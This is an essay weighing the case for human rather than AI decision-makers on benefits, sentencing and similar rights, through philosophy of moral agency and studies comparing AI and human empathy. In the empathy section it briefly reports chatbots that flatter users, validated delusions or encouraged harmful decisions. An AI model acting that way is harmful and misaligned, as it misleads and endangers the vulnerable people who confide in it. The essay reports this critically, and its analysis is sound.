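# Compassion, fairness and accountability in AI decisions, and the case for human decision-makers

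## The claim and the argument behind it

Public agencies, courts, banks and employers use software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who receives a welfare benefit, who gets a loan and which prisoner is released early. Much of this software is data-driven, meaning that its outputs depend on patterns learned from data. Data-driven systems range from statistical risk scores to large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An automated decision is one in which such a system settles a person's case and no human judgment could change the result.

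Many philosophers, lawyers and legislators hold that software should not determine people's rights, because it lacks moral qualities that the job requires. Three of these qualities dominate the debate. Compassion means noticing another's suffering, being moved by it and wanting to relieve it. Fairness concerns both whether like cases get like results and whether the procedure gives the person a hearing, reasons and respect. Accountability means being obliged to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

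Criminal sentencing is a common example. In a December 2018 commentary on machine learning, Human Rights Watch granted that a well-trained algorithm might sentence more "rationally" than a hungry, angry or prejudiced judge. It still objected, arguing that a fair judgment and human dignity depend as much on truly hearing the accused, with "compassion, empathy, and one's lived human experience", as on calculating risk.

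Human Rights Watch makes two claims in a single sentence and offers evidence for neither. The claims need different support. Someone could in principle test whether compassion helps judges reach fair judgments by comparing the sentences judges impose. The appeal to dignity is about what the court owes the accused whatever the punishment, so that comparison could not settle it.

The international lawyer Yuval Shany (2025) separates the two kinds of reason more sharply in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, which proposes a right to a human decision among other new rights. Some of his reasons concern the quality of automated decisions, which may be arbitrary, opaque, biased or unsafe, and for which it may be hard to find anyone to hold accountable. Better engineering and better law could fix most of these problems. He also objects, "at a deeper level", that AI systems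 are unable "to feel and authentically convey emotions, including empathy and compassion". He adds that algorithms reduce a person to a set of data, and that people may find it humiliating to live under the authority of machines.

The point about authority is separate from the point about feeling. In *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, a 2024 post, Shany observes that whoever has the power to decide another person's fate stands above that person, so automated decisions may suggest, at least to some, that machines rank above human beings. Someone who objects to that ranking would have much the same objection to a machine with real compassion, because it would still be set over people.

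### The argument in four steps

Most versions of the case for human decision-makers fit the following pattern.

1. An agent with compassion, fairness and accountability should make the decisions that affect people's rights.
2. Data-driven systems cannot have these values.
3. Human officials do have them, and use them.
4. So humans should make these decisions.

Even if steps 1 and 2 hold, they show only that software should not decide, not that a human should, because the available officials might lack the same values, or have them but seldom act on them. The argument therefore also needs the claim about officials in step 3, which advocates usually leave unstated. Human Rights Watch comes closer than most to addressing it. Its commentary opens by admitting that emotion, prejudice and even low blood sugar cloud human judgment, and it proposes improving the judges. The premise then becomes that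 judges could exercise compassion under better conditions, which is easier to believe than that they already do, but much harder to test.

Step 1 rests on the view that a decision of this kind is acceptable only if the decision-maker can feel, understand or answer for it. We can call this the inner-state view. The philosopher Carissa Véliz provides some support for it by arguing that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they feel nothing. The rival outcome view holds that we should judge a decision-maker by the quality of its decisions and not by its inner states. The American law professors Eugene Volokh and Aziz Huq have defended versions of this view. Its holders dispute step 1. They can agree that software feels nothing, because they think nobody has shown why the person subject to the decision should mind.

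The positions in this dispute overlap more than their labels might suggest. Even Shany notes that people may have good reason to insist that AI systems meet higher-than-human standards in fields such as health care, which is an argument from outcomes.

### Weizenbaum's objection

The worry is older than machine learning. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, generally regarded as the first chatbot. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the client do most of the talking. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how ELIZA scanned each typed sentence from left to right and looked up every word in a dictionary of keywords. Each keyword had rules for taking the sentence apart, and some keywords outranked others. For example, "everybody" outranked "I" because people who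 say "everybody" often have someone specific in mind, and ELIZA could then print "Who in particular are you thinking of". The program had no other way of dealing with what the person meant. Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly and deeply people confided in it anyway.

By 1972 Weizenbaum was also worried about responsibility. He wrote that no human was responsible any longer for "what the machine says", so people had no basis for challenging it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he turned these worries into a general prohibition. In a passage that Berry quotes, he wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but "ought not be given such tasks". They might reach correct decisions in some cases, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This is a very pure form of the inner-state view, because Weizenbaum concedes that the decisions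 might be correct and still objects.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote a hostile review of the book. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lose in the process. He set no limit in principle on how intelligent a computer could become, but he argued that its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs because it does not learn about the world as a human being does. His main fear about machine therapy was that patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects.

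The lobotomy comparison supports Weizenbaum's argument less than it seems to. Lobotomy is a bad cure because it harms the patient, and someone who holds the outcome view can count that harm like any other. The same applies to the claim that patients will come to think of themselves as objects, which is a prediction about effects and could turn out true or false. To defeat the outcome view, Weizenbaum would need to identify a wrong that remains even when nobody ends up worse off. His remark about unacceptable bases suggests one, but he does not explain enough about what makes a basis unacceptable.

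Weizenbaum's reply to McCarthy also contains a passage that is awkward for step 3, the claim that human officials use the values they have. He wrote that many surgeons spend so many years seeing patients as things to cut and sew that they come to see them as nothing more, and eventually see everyone that way. He thought similar remarks applied to other professions. Judges and benefits officers also process people in large numbers, so it is hard to see why they would be exempt.

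Another reviewer, Bruce Buchanan (1976), condensed the book into a short argument in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe; therefore it is wrong to have computers deal with human affairs. This argument has no premise about how human decision-makers behave, and Buchanan noticed the gap. He objected that, pushed to extremes, the position ranks even the worst human decision-makers above the best program anyone will ever write. He also doubted the moral premise, since people sometimes want anonymous treatment, as when they vote. He wanted a competent manager who understands the basis of a program's output and stays willing to override it, and a program that can display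 its line of reasoning. Much current law on human oversight calls for roughly the same two things.

In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, the lawyer D'Amato (1977) asked whether a computer could do a judge's work, as a way of testing whether the law, and not the judge's personal inclinations, settles cases. Someone who wants the rule of law rather than the rule of persons is suspicious of the judge's own experience and sympathies, whereas Human Rights Watch wants more of them in the courtroom.

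### What it means to reproduce a value

Step 2, the claim that data-driven systems cannot have these values, is hard to assess until one knows what having or reproducing a value would involve. There are at least three things it could mean:

- **Matching the outputs.** The system gives the decisions, and the words, that a person with the value would give.
- **Doing the same work.** Some process inside the system picks out what the value is sensitive to, such as a person's distress or a relevant likeness between two cases, and lets it bear on the result much as the value does in a person.
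- **Having the value.** For compassion this includes being moved by someone's suffering, which on the usual understanding takes a being that can feel.

ELIZA shows that a program can respond as a compassionate person would without having any compassion. The Guardian's *A certain danger lurks there* reprints a sample conversation from Weizenbaum's own article on the program. The user typed that her boyfriend said she was depressed much of the time, and ELIZA printed "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". A kind listener might have said exactly that. But ELIZA was not sorry, and nothing else in the program served the function of compassion. A keyword triggered a template, and the same words typed as a joke would have triggered it too. This is only one sentence, though, and over a longer conversation ELIZA's replies soon stop resembling a kind person's. The resemblance is a matter of degree,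 and later systems sustain it for much longer.

The hardest thing to establish is usually whether a system does the same work internally, and a good output does not show that it does. An investigator would have to examine the system's internal computation or test it on cases varied enough to expose a shortcut. Some cases could describe the same hardship in unfamiliar words, and others could use the language of hardship where there is none.

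The argument for human decision-makers is valid only if steps 1 and 2 use "compassion" in the same sense. If step 1 requires only an agent that decides as a compassionate person would, then step 2 must mean that no system can make such decisions, which is a risky empirical claim. If step 1 instead requires an agent that really feels compassion, step 2 is far more plausible, but step 1 then needs a defence of why feeling compassion matters beyond deciding well. Much of the argument's appeal comes from using the first sense in step 1 and the second in step 2, which makes each step easy to accept.

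The three values also differ in what they require. Accountability, as defined above, is a position within an institution in which somebody can demand an explanation from you and make you bear consequences. A person can hold that position without feeling anything about it. Fairness in the result may depend only on the pattern of decisions, in which case an AI that made the same decisions as a fair person would produce equally fair results. Compassion depends most on inner life, so an argument that works for compassion does not necessarily apply to the other two.

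### One case and three kinds of system

In an invented case, a woman receives a benefit on condition that she returns a review form within thirty days. Her child falls seriously ill and spends those weeks in hospital. She sends the form twelve days late, with a letter explaining what happened. Under the regulations, a late form ends the payments unless the agency chooses to accept it.

A *rule-based program* applies conditions that people wrote beforehand. One such rule might stop payments if the form arrived after day thirty and the file shows no exemption code. If the drafters exempted claimants who are themselves in hospital but did not think of parents at a child's bedside, the payments stop for this woman and everyone like her. Strictly speaking, such a program is not data-driven, because it learns nothing from data, but the objection began with a program of this type, ELIZA. Any compassion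 in the rules comes from the people who wrote them, who felt it in advance for the claimants they managed to imagine. Accountability is comparatively simple, because an investigator can find the condition that decided the case and ask who approved it.

A *statistical risk score* estimates how likely an event is from how often it occurred in past cases with similar recorded features. The agency might want to predict whether a late claimant has stopped being entitled to the benefit. A common method, logistic regression, adds up weighted features into a total $z$ and converts it into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The computer sets the weights so that the probabilities fit the past cases as closely as possible. Suppose the total starts at −2, each day of lateness adds 0.04, and a recent change of address adds 0.9. If the woman has recently moved, her total is −2 + 0.48 + 0.9 = −0.62, which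 gives a probability of about 0.35. If the agency stops payments at 0.30 and above, she loses her benefit. If she had not moved, the probability would have been about 0.18 and she would have kept it.

The hospital stay doesn't affect the score, because the data have no column for it. If one were added, its weight would reflect whether parents with a child in hospital had turned out to be still entitled in the past. That may well work in her favour, but the weight would measure how well the fact predicts entitlement, and her hardship itself would still have no weight. The score also depends on what happened to other people, so the charge of unfairness to the individual is stronger here than against a fixed rule.

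A *large language model* is a large network of adjustable numbers that produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, then adjust it further, often using people's ratings of its answers. To use it on this case, the agency would supply the regulations, the form and the woman's letter. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until there is a decision with reasons. Nobody needs to have foreseen a child in hospital, because the letter mentions it and the training text contains many accounts of sick children and of people making allowances for their parents. So the output may well be a decision to accept the form, in a letter kinder than many officials would write.

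The decision may also change if the woman writes less fluently. The model will give reasons whenever someone asks, but those reasons are more generated text and need not describe the computation that produced the decision. Buchanan's request for a program that displays its line of reasoning is therefore harder to satisfy here than with the fixed rule. Still, when the model decides as a compassionate official would have, an advocate of human decision-makers can no longer object that the decision is worse. The advocate has to argue instead that nobody was moved by the woman's letter, and that this matters even though she keeps her benefit.

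## Whether acting for moral reasons requires feeling

An advocate can object even when the language model lets the woman keep her benefit, because the model did not act for a moral reason. The child's illness changed the model's output but did not matter to the model, because nothing matters to something that feels nothing. On this view, software cannot be a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for its actions. The view assumes that moral agency depends on sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad.

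### The moral zombie argument

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues directly that acting for moral reasons requires feeling. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a human being molecule for molecule and behaves just like one, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. A moral zombie gives to charity, betrays people and protects the vulnerable much as we do, but never feels empathy or guilt. It could do good and harm, but so can a hurricane, so this alone does not make it a moral agent. Véliz thinks the idea of a zombie stops making sense once we call it a moral agent. She also thinks that algorithms already partly resemble moral zombies, since they help decide who gets hired or jailed without feeling anything.

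Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A being that cannot feel pleasure or pain cannot value anything.
2. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
3. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer to others for what it does.
4. Algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz's argument depends mainly on the claim that valuing requires feeling. She holds that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without knowing from experience what pain is like. An unfeeling system's "values" would be items on a list, perhaps each with a number showing its importance. She imagines a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. She argues that the struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no desire to help and no idea how aching arms feel. She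 thinks a general sense of pleasure and pain is enough for sympathy, so someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

The step from valuing to acting comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that people never act on beliefs alone but need some passion to move them. On this view, when we realise we might badly hurt someone, we remember what pain feels like and flinch, which holds us back.

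Véliz goes through eight things philosophers have meant by "autonomy" to show what moral agency requires. She finds most of them irrelevant. For example, a tornado operates without human help, but that does not make it an agent. She keeps two, governing oneself and responding to reasons, and argues that algorithms do neither because they cannot assess the goals people give them. Some programs find customers for expensive, low-quality for-profit colleges by looking for people in poor postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. These programs can't question whether this is wrong, and they can't resign. Nor does she think they are accountable. An accountable agent recognises other people's claims and can be blamed or punished for ignoring them, but locking up a robot would only be for show, because the robot does not value its freedom.

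Véliz admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but adds that she cannot prove it of rocks either. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms feel, and suspects that sentience may require a biological body.

Much of this evidence does not concern feeling. The college-marketing programs fail as moral agents because they cannot question their goals, a limitation that a program might have or lack whether or not it could feel pain. The zombie is a better test because, by definition, it questions its goals as people do and differs from them only in having no experiences. Véliz is more cautious about zombies, saying it is "unclear" whether they have motives of their own and "questionable" whether they respond to reasons, at least in some moral cases. Her support for the claim about sentience is therefore weaker than the number of examples suggests.

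She also worries that, in practice, if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the designers and managers who caused the harm will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about calling algorithms moral agents, but it does not show that they aren't. A junior official is a moral agent, and her manager can still be to blame for what she does on his orders.

### Right acts done for no reason

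Even if no algorithm is a moral agent, that alone does not show that people should object when one decides their case. A thermostat is not a moral agent either, and nobody wants a human official to replace it. Advocates of human decision-makers must also argue that a correct decision is worse when it is not made for moral reasons.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to autonomous weapons, which would choose their own targets and attack them. Their first objection is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. Their second objection would apply even to a machine that never made moral mistakes.

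The second objection compares the machine to two human soldiers. One is a sociopath who cannot appreciate moral reasons, and the other is a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates. Both happen to attack only legitimate targets, yet most of us would be uneasy about sending either of them. Purves and colleagues attribute this unease to the soldiers' reasons for acting. The racist acts for a terrible reason, while the sociopath, like the machine, acts for no moral reason.

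If this is right, better engineering will not remove the objection. A system errs when its decision does not fit the facts that ought to settle the case. The objection is that those facts are not the system's reasons for its decisions, and this can be true of every decision even if the system never errs.

Purves and colleagues think it always counts against autonomous weapons that they do not act for moral reasons, but that other considerations can outweigh this, for example if the weapons made far fewer moral mistakes than soldiers do. Applied to the benefits agency, the argument gives some reason to have an official decide. But neither the argument nor the soldier cases show how many wrongly stopped payments would outweigh that reason.

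The argument about killing also applies, to some extent, to a decision about a late form. Purves and colleagues say that a police officer's intentions matter to how we judge her actions even when she is carrying out official duties, and a benefits officer is in much the same position. They are less worried about driverless cars, whose advantage would be avoiding factual and practical mistakes, such as reacting too slowly. Deciding whether to excuse a mother who was at the hospital is much more of a moral judgment than keeping a car in its lane.

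Our unease about the soldiers may instead come from expected harm, which the outcome view already counts. A sociopath with a gun is dangerous in real life, and we may still distrust him after a philosopher tells us that he will never misbehave. The racist soldier is a poor guide to machines for a different reason, which is that we can condemn him for his hatred, and a machine has none.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason may be morally preferable to human soldiers, who probably act for the right reasons, but not always. Only an idealised picture of soldiers would justify preferring them for their reasons. The same argument applies in a benefits office. If an official rejects a late form because he dislikes the claimant's accent, he acts for a bad reason, and it is not obvious that the claimant should prefer him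 to a program that rejects the form for no reason of its own.

Purves and colleagues partly answer this. They acknowledge that some sociopaths will slip into any army, but see an important difference between tolerating them and deliberately deploying them in large numbers. Likewise, an agency that tolerates a few callous officials is not choosing callousness as its policy. This distinction helps if callous or prejudiced officials are rare. But if the job itself makes people callous, as Weizenbaum thought surgery did, the agency that keeps employing them has made much the same choice as the one that buys the software.

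### Moral agency without feeling

Some philosophers deny that moral agents need feelings in the first place. The most radical version comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, who defend what they call "mind-less morality". They start from the idea that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer has chosen to look at. At a given level, an agent must have three abilities:

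- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on what an observer can measure. If $h(a)$ is the measured harm done by each action $a$ and $T$ is the limit, an agent is good if $h(a) \le T$ for all its actions, and evil if $h(a) > T$ for even one. On this account, animals and organisations can be moral agents too. Floridi and Sanders accept this as a drawback of their approach, and they separate being a moral agent from being responsible. As Véliz reports their view, an agent is "accountable" for a good or evil act simply by being its source, and it is responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. This sense of accountability requires much less than the one that matters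 for officials. Véliz replies that calling something a moral agent already implies that we can praise or blame it.

The choice of level matters in practice. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, compares the user's view of a system with the designer's. A program may look adaptable to its users while its designer can see that it runs on a fixed table it cannot modify. According to the reply, such a program is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. A language model is hard to place on this scheme because its responses change over the course of a conversation, but in ordinary use the numbers its developers set in training stay the same.

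Mind-less morality may be useful in computer ethics, but it adds little to the argument about officials and software. Someone who wants an official to appreciate her child's illness will not be satisfied to hear that the software counts as a moral agent because its measured harms stay below a limit. Supporters of the outcome view could already cite the same measurements without mentioning agency.

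Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, is a more serious challenge to Véliz because it keeps the usual, demanding idea of a moral agent. Semler distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences that feel like something, from access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, memory and other mental work. Moral agents need access consciousness, Semler says, but they can do without experience. The paper defends this for four capacities:

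- **Intentional action.** Acting on purpose takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and many of these come with no particular feeling. Believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, and neither does wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard.
- **Moral concepts.** A being that had never felt pain could still know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks that this is enough to know its obligations.
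- **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** The agent has to notice morally relevant facts, treat them as counting for or against an action, and decide differently when they are different. There are ways of doing each of these without feeling anything.
- **Moral understanding.** The agent must be able to follow and give explanations of why something is wrong, and apply them to similar new cases. These are abilities to reason.

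Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, defends a similar view on different grounds. On this account, moral agents need intentional states, responsiveness to moral reasons and autonomy, but not necessarily consciousness. One argument is that people competently judge which beings are moral agents without knowing which non-human beings are conscious, so consciousness can hardly be part of what they are judging. Gudmunsen still thinks that no existing artificial agent qualifies, because those that respond to moral reasons do so by deferring to the morality of others, and systems that people design are generally not autonomous.

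Véliz and Semler's disagreement depends on what a desire is. Both appeal to Hume. Véliz takes from him the claim that action requires a passion, and she assumes that passions are felt. Semler relies on a modern theory, also called Humean, that defines a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. On that theory, a system without feelings could want other people to be well off if it had a state that played this role. Hume himself wrote that some passions are calm and known more by their effects than by any feeling, so his work does not clearly support Véliz. She could still say that a state that only guides behaviour does not amount to caring about anyone, but she would need a separate argument for this, because Hume's point about motivation does not establish it.

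### Three test cases

*Duty without sympathy.* Immanuel Kant described a man whose own grief has extinguished his sympathy for others, but who still helps them because it is his duty. Kant thought the man's help had genuine moral worth only then. Imagine a benefits officer who feels nothing on reading the woman's letter but accepts the form because it would be unjust to penalise a parent for staying with a sick child. She seems to act for a very good moral reason, which casts doubt on the idea that a felt passion must motivate such an act.

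Véliz can reply that her argument requires only the capacity to feel, and that the officer has suffered at other times. Véliz would then have to explain why the decision required a capacity that played no part in it. Perhaps the officer learned what hardship is from her past suffering. Feeling would then matter as a way of learning about hardship, and Semler argues that there are other ways to learn the same things. The officer also shows that someone can act as a moral agent without feeling compassion, so an advocate who insists on compassion is asking for more than moral agency.

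Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but they lack guilt and sympathy for their victims. Véliz uses them to show that intelligence does not by itself bring moral agency. However, psychopaths are sentient, so if they are not full moral agents, they must lack something other than sentience. Véliz accepts this, holding that sentience is necessary but may not be sufficient, and that moral emotions such as compassion may also be needed. She also points to evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, which might mean that they are less sentient than other people. This correlation would not show what a being with no feeling at all could do.

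The case of psychopaths also challenges Semler's view. Psychopaths are often good at working out what others feel (cognitive empathy) without sharing the feeling (affective empathy), and Semler's unfeeling agent would have the same combination. If psychopaths fail as moral agents because they lack affective empathy, the unfeeling agent should fail too. Semler offers two replies. Psychopaths may be bad moral agents who understand morality and choose to ignore it, or they may fail because of poor rational self-control. Both are possible, and because real psychopaths differ from other people in several ways, studying them is unlikely to isolate the effect of feeling.

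Semler imagines a zombie, a being without feelings, that has harmed someone. It knows that it did wrong, can explain why and offers to compensate the victim, but it has no idea how being harmed feels. Semler sees no good reason to deny that it is morally responsible. This case is the most direct challenge to the claim that valuing requires feeling, because the zombie lacks only feeling.

Véliz imagines a woman asking a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie stops, but if it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason. Yet the zombie could know that the woman badly wants the pressure to end and that ignoring her would wrong her. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and we still expect them to get off someone's foot and think they understand why. Those people do have other feelings, and Véliz would say that these make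 up for the missing pain. Semler similarly concedes that all the familiar examples of understanding without experience involve conscious people, and that the claim about wholly unfeeling agents is therefore partly speculative.

Most people will probably judge the zombie case according to their view of desire, so it does not settle much. But it does show what advocates of human officials still have to argue. Semler gives the example of robot judges. If an unfeeling robot could be a moral agent, anyone who wants to keep it from sentencing people must explain why sentencing in particular requires a conscious agent.

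*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an article in The Gradient, argues that military robots will sometimes err, and that useful ones would have to interpret and respond to people's expressions of blame. Such a robot would take in criticism and act differently next time, which is part of what we want from a person at fault. But it would not suffer, so its response would not satisfy anyone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

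### What language models change

Véliz wrote in 2021 that you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it one way or another. This no longer describes the systems people use. If the woman adds to her letter that the hospital had moved her child to another city, a language model may change its decision without anyone reprogramming it. Whether that counts as persuasion is debatable, but the reason would have affected the decision through its meaning, even though nobody had anticipated the letter.

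Language models also weaken the objection that morality cannot be turned into rules. Véliz imagines a programmer who tells a robot not to make people cry, has to add an exception for vaccinating children, and never finishes listing exceptions. Nobody writes such a list for a language model, which learns the difference between a vaccination and an assault from its training text. It may still rely on proxies that fail in unfamiliar cases, but finding out now requires testing. Semler argues that the difficulty of writing rules is a problem with how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

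On Semler's account of responding to reasons, a decision should depend on the morally relevant facts, not the wording. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave realistic dilemmas to several models and to samples of Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did. But most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reversed the question, even though the morally relevant facts had not changed. The human participants did not have this bias. The bias seems to have come from the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which suggests that developers could reduce it, and newer models may already do better.

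Even if the model's answers were perfectly consistent, it might still not be making moral judgments. *Machines and Moral Judgment*, from AI Impacts, describes such judgments as both cognitive and conative, meaning that they resemble beliefs in one respect and desires in another. A model that writes "the payments should continue" might have the belief-like part but nothing that functions as a desire. To find out, researchers have to examine its internal processes.

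In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic found patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. He added one of these patterns to a model's computation while it was running and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the added concept about a fifth of the time. Since the concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, the model's report must have depended on its internal state. But it missed the concept most of the time, which is a reason not to rely on a model's account of why it decided a case.

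In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in a language model. The term "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes side by side, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. If a model has a workspace like this, which ELIZA lacked, the woman's hardship could affect its decision, its stated reasons and its answers to later questions all at once.

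A workspace would be evidence of access consciousness, which Semler requires of any moral agent. How strongly it would also support the claim that the model has experiences depends on one's theory of consciousness. Some supporters of global workspace theory think being conscious is nothing more than having information available in this way, so they would treat a close enough structure as real evidence of experience. Someone who suspects, as Véliz does, that feeling requires a biological body would give it little weight. Even a model that has experiences is sentient only if some of them feel good or bad. A model's representation of the woman's distress could influence its decision without the model itself suffering.

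We can't learn much about whether a model feels sympathy by asking it. Its training text is full of people describing their feelings, so it could probably produce convincing descriptions of sympathy whether or not it had any. Its developers may also have trained it to affirm or deny having feelings, in which case its answer mostly reflects their choices.

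## Compassion: what systems can show and what they may lack

A language model that feels nothing could still have other parts of compassion. Suppose an official reads the letter from the woman whose child was in hospital and responds with compassion. The official recognises that the woman is suffering, understands why, feels moved, wants to help and then does so, perhaps making a personal sacrifice. Recognising the suffering and understanding its cause together make up cognitive empathy. Being moved may include affective empathy, which psychologists also call emotional empathy, and wanting to help is motivational empathy or empathic concern.

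Psychologists do not use these terms consistently. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Davis complains that everybody has a definition of empathy "but nobody agrees", and asks researchers to specify which part they mean. Whether an AI system counts as empathetic can depend on the definition. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. AI systems can plausibly meet that definition, so excluding them because they cannot feel means applying a stricter standard than health care usually does.

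### Which parts present systems have

Language models are good at recognising distress that someone has put into words. In an experiment described in a University of Southern California news release (USC, 2024), AI detected emotions better than untrained people did. A model can usually work out the cause too, and could explain why a parent at a hospital bedside would forget a form. Because its reply changes with the details of a claimant's letter, it probably has something that works like cognitive empathy, which ELIZA's keyword rules did not provide. But a model receives only what people type, while an official across a counter might notice that a claimant who says she is coping looks exhausted.

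Feeling moved is the part of compassion that AI systems are most likely to lack, and they have no clear advantage even in appearing moved. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate short pieces of relationship advice, half written by people and half by OpenAI's GPT-4. In their second experiment, with 500 participants, the AI texts averaged 4.17 out of 5 for seeming to detect the other person's emotional state, against 3.50 for the human texts. The two sets of texts did not differ reliably in whether the author seemed to have experienced similar emotions or situations, although only a human writer could truthfully claim to have been in a similar situation.

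The AI texts also scored higher for seeming motivated to engage with the other person's feelings, at 4.28 against 3.93. It is harder to say whether a model has anything that works like a wish to help. Training on people's ratings favours answers that people like, and people like hearing that they are right. To distinguish a wish to help from a tendency to please, researchers need cases where the two conflict. Some chatbots have done badly in such cases. According to the Association for Psychological Science, researchers have documented systems that validated delusions or encouraged harmful decisions. So if models do have something like a wish to help, it is unreliable.

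As far as anyone knows, current AI systems give up nothing they value when they help someone. Each answer uses electricity and computing time, but the operator pays for both. An official who accepts a form after the deadline, by contrast, may have to defend the decision to her supervisor or stay late to finish her other cases.

### Comparisons with human writers

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) make the most direct comparison with trained people in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. They wrote ten short accounts of personal experiences, half happy and half painful, and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. Participants read the replies in pairs, one by the model and one by a person. They rated the compassion of each from 1 to 5 and chose the better one. The compassion score combined judgments of whether the reply reflected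 the writer's emotional state, whether it was compassionate and whether it was impersonal, which lowered the score.

In the first of four experiments, the human replies came from five people the research team had picked from ten as the most compassionate writers. The 54 raters, who did not know who had written what, gave the AI replies an average of 4.08 and the human ones 3.50. The difference was 0.73 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

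For the third experiment, the researchers recruited five volunteers from a Toronto crisis helpline, all trained to support callers in psychological distress. The 126 raters, out of 247, who saw no labels scored the AI replies 0.83 points higher than the volunteers' and preferred them 74% of the time. The advantage was larger for painful experiences than for happy ones. In the fourth experiment, 58 raters who knew the source of every reply still found the AI replies more understanding ($d$ = 0.51), more validating (0.59) and more caring (1.02).

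This is good evidence that GPT-4 wrote more compassionate-sounding messages than a few trained people did, but weaker evidence that AI can do the volunteers' job. They normally work by telephone, where they can ask questions and adjust their tone, but here they wrote one message about an imaginary stranger. Raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected amateurs, which suggests that their training did not help much with this task. The raters were also onlookers rather than people being comforted about their own troubles.

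Doctors have done even worse in such comparisons. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, covers eight studies that measured empathy. Most found AI answers at least as empathetic as doctors', and one found no significant difference. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, licensed clinicians compared answers to 195 questions from an online forum and judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors'. In another study, 64 patients rated the empathy of answers to 100 real questions without knowing who wrote the answers. They gave ChatGPT 4.18 out of 5 and doctors 2.70.

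The chatbot's answers in the forum study were significantly longer than the doctors', so part of the gap may come from the doctors having less time to write. The gap still matters, because patients and claimants usually deal with professionals who are short of time, but it is weak evidence of how compassionate those professionals could be with more time.

The size of the AI advantage also depends heavily on who writes the human replies. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, report an advantage of 0.83 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants wrote them. The advantage fell to 0.18 when the replies came from good amateur writers and crisis responders. Some of the fall may be because the second set of situations included happy ones, where AI's advantage is smaller.

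### What the label changes

People value the same reply less when they think a machine wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some to a human. Participants rated the replies attributed to a human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The result held for replies of different lengths and for several language models. Participants who suspected that their human correspondent had used AI also rated the reply lower, although nobody had suggested this to them.

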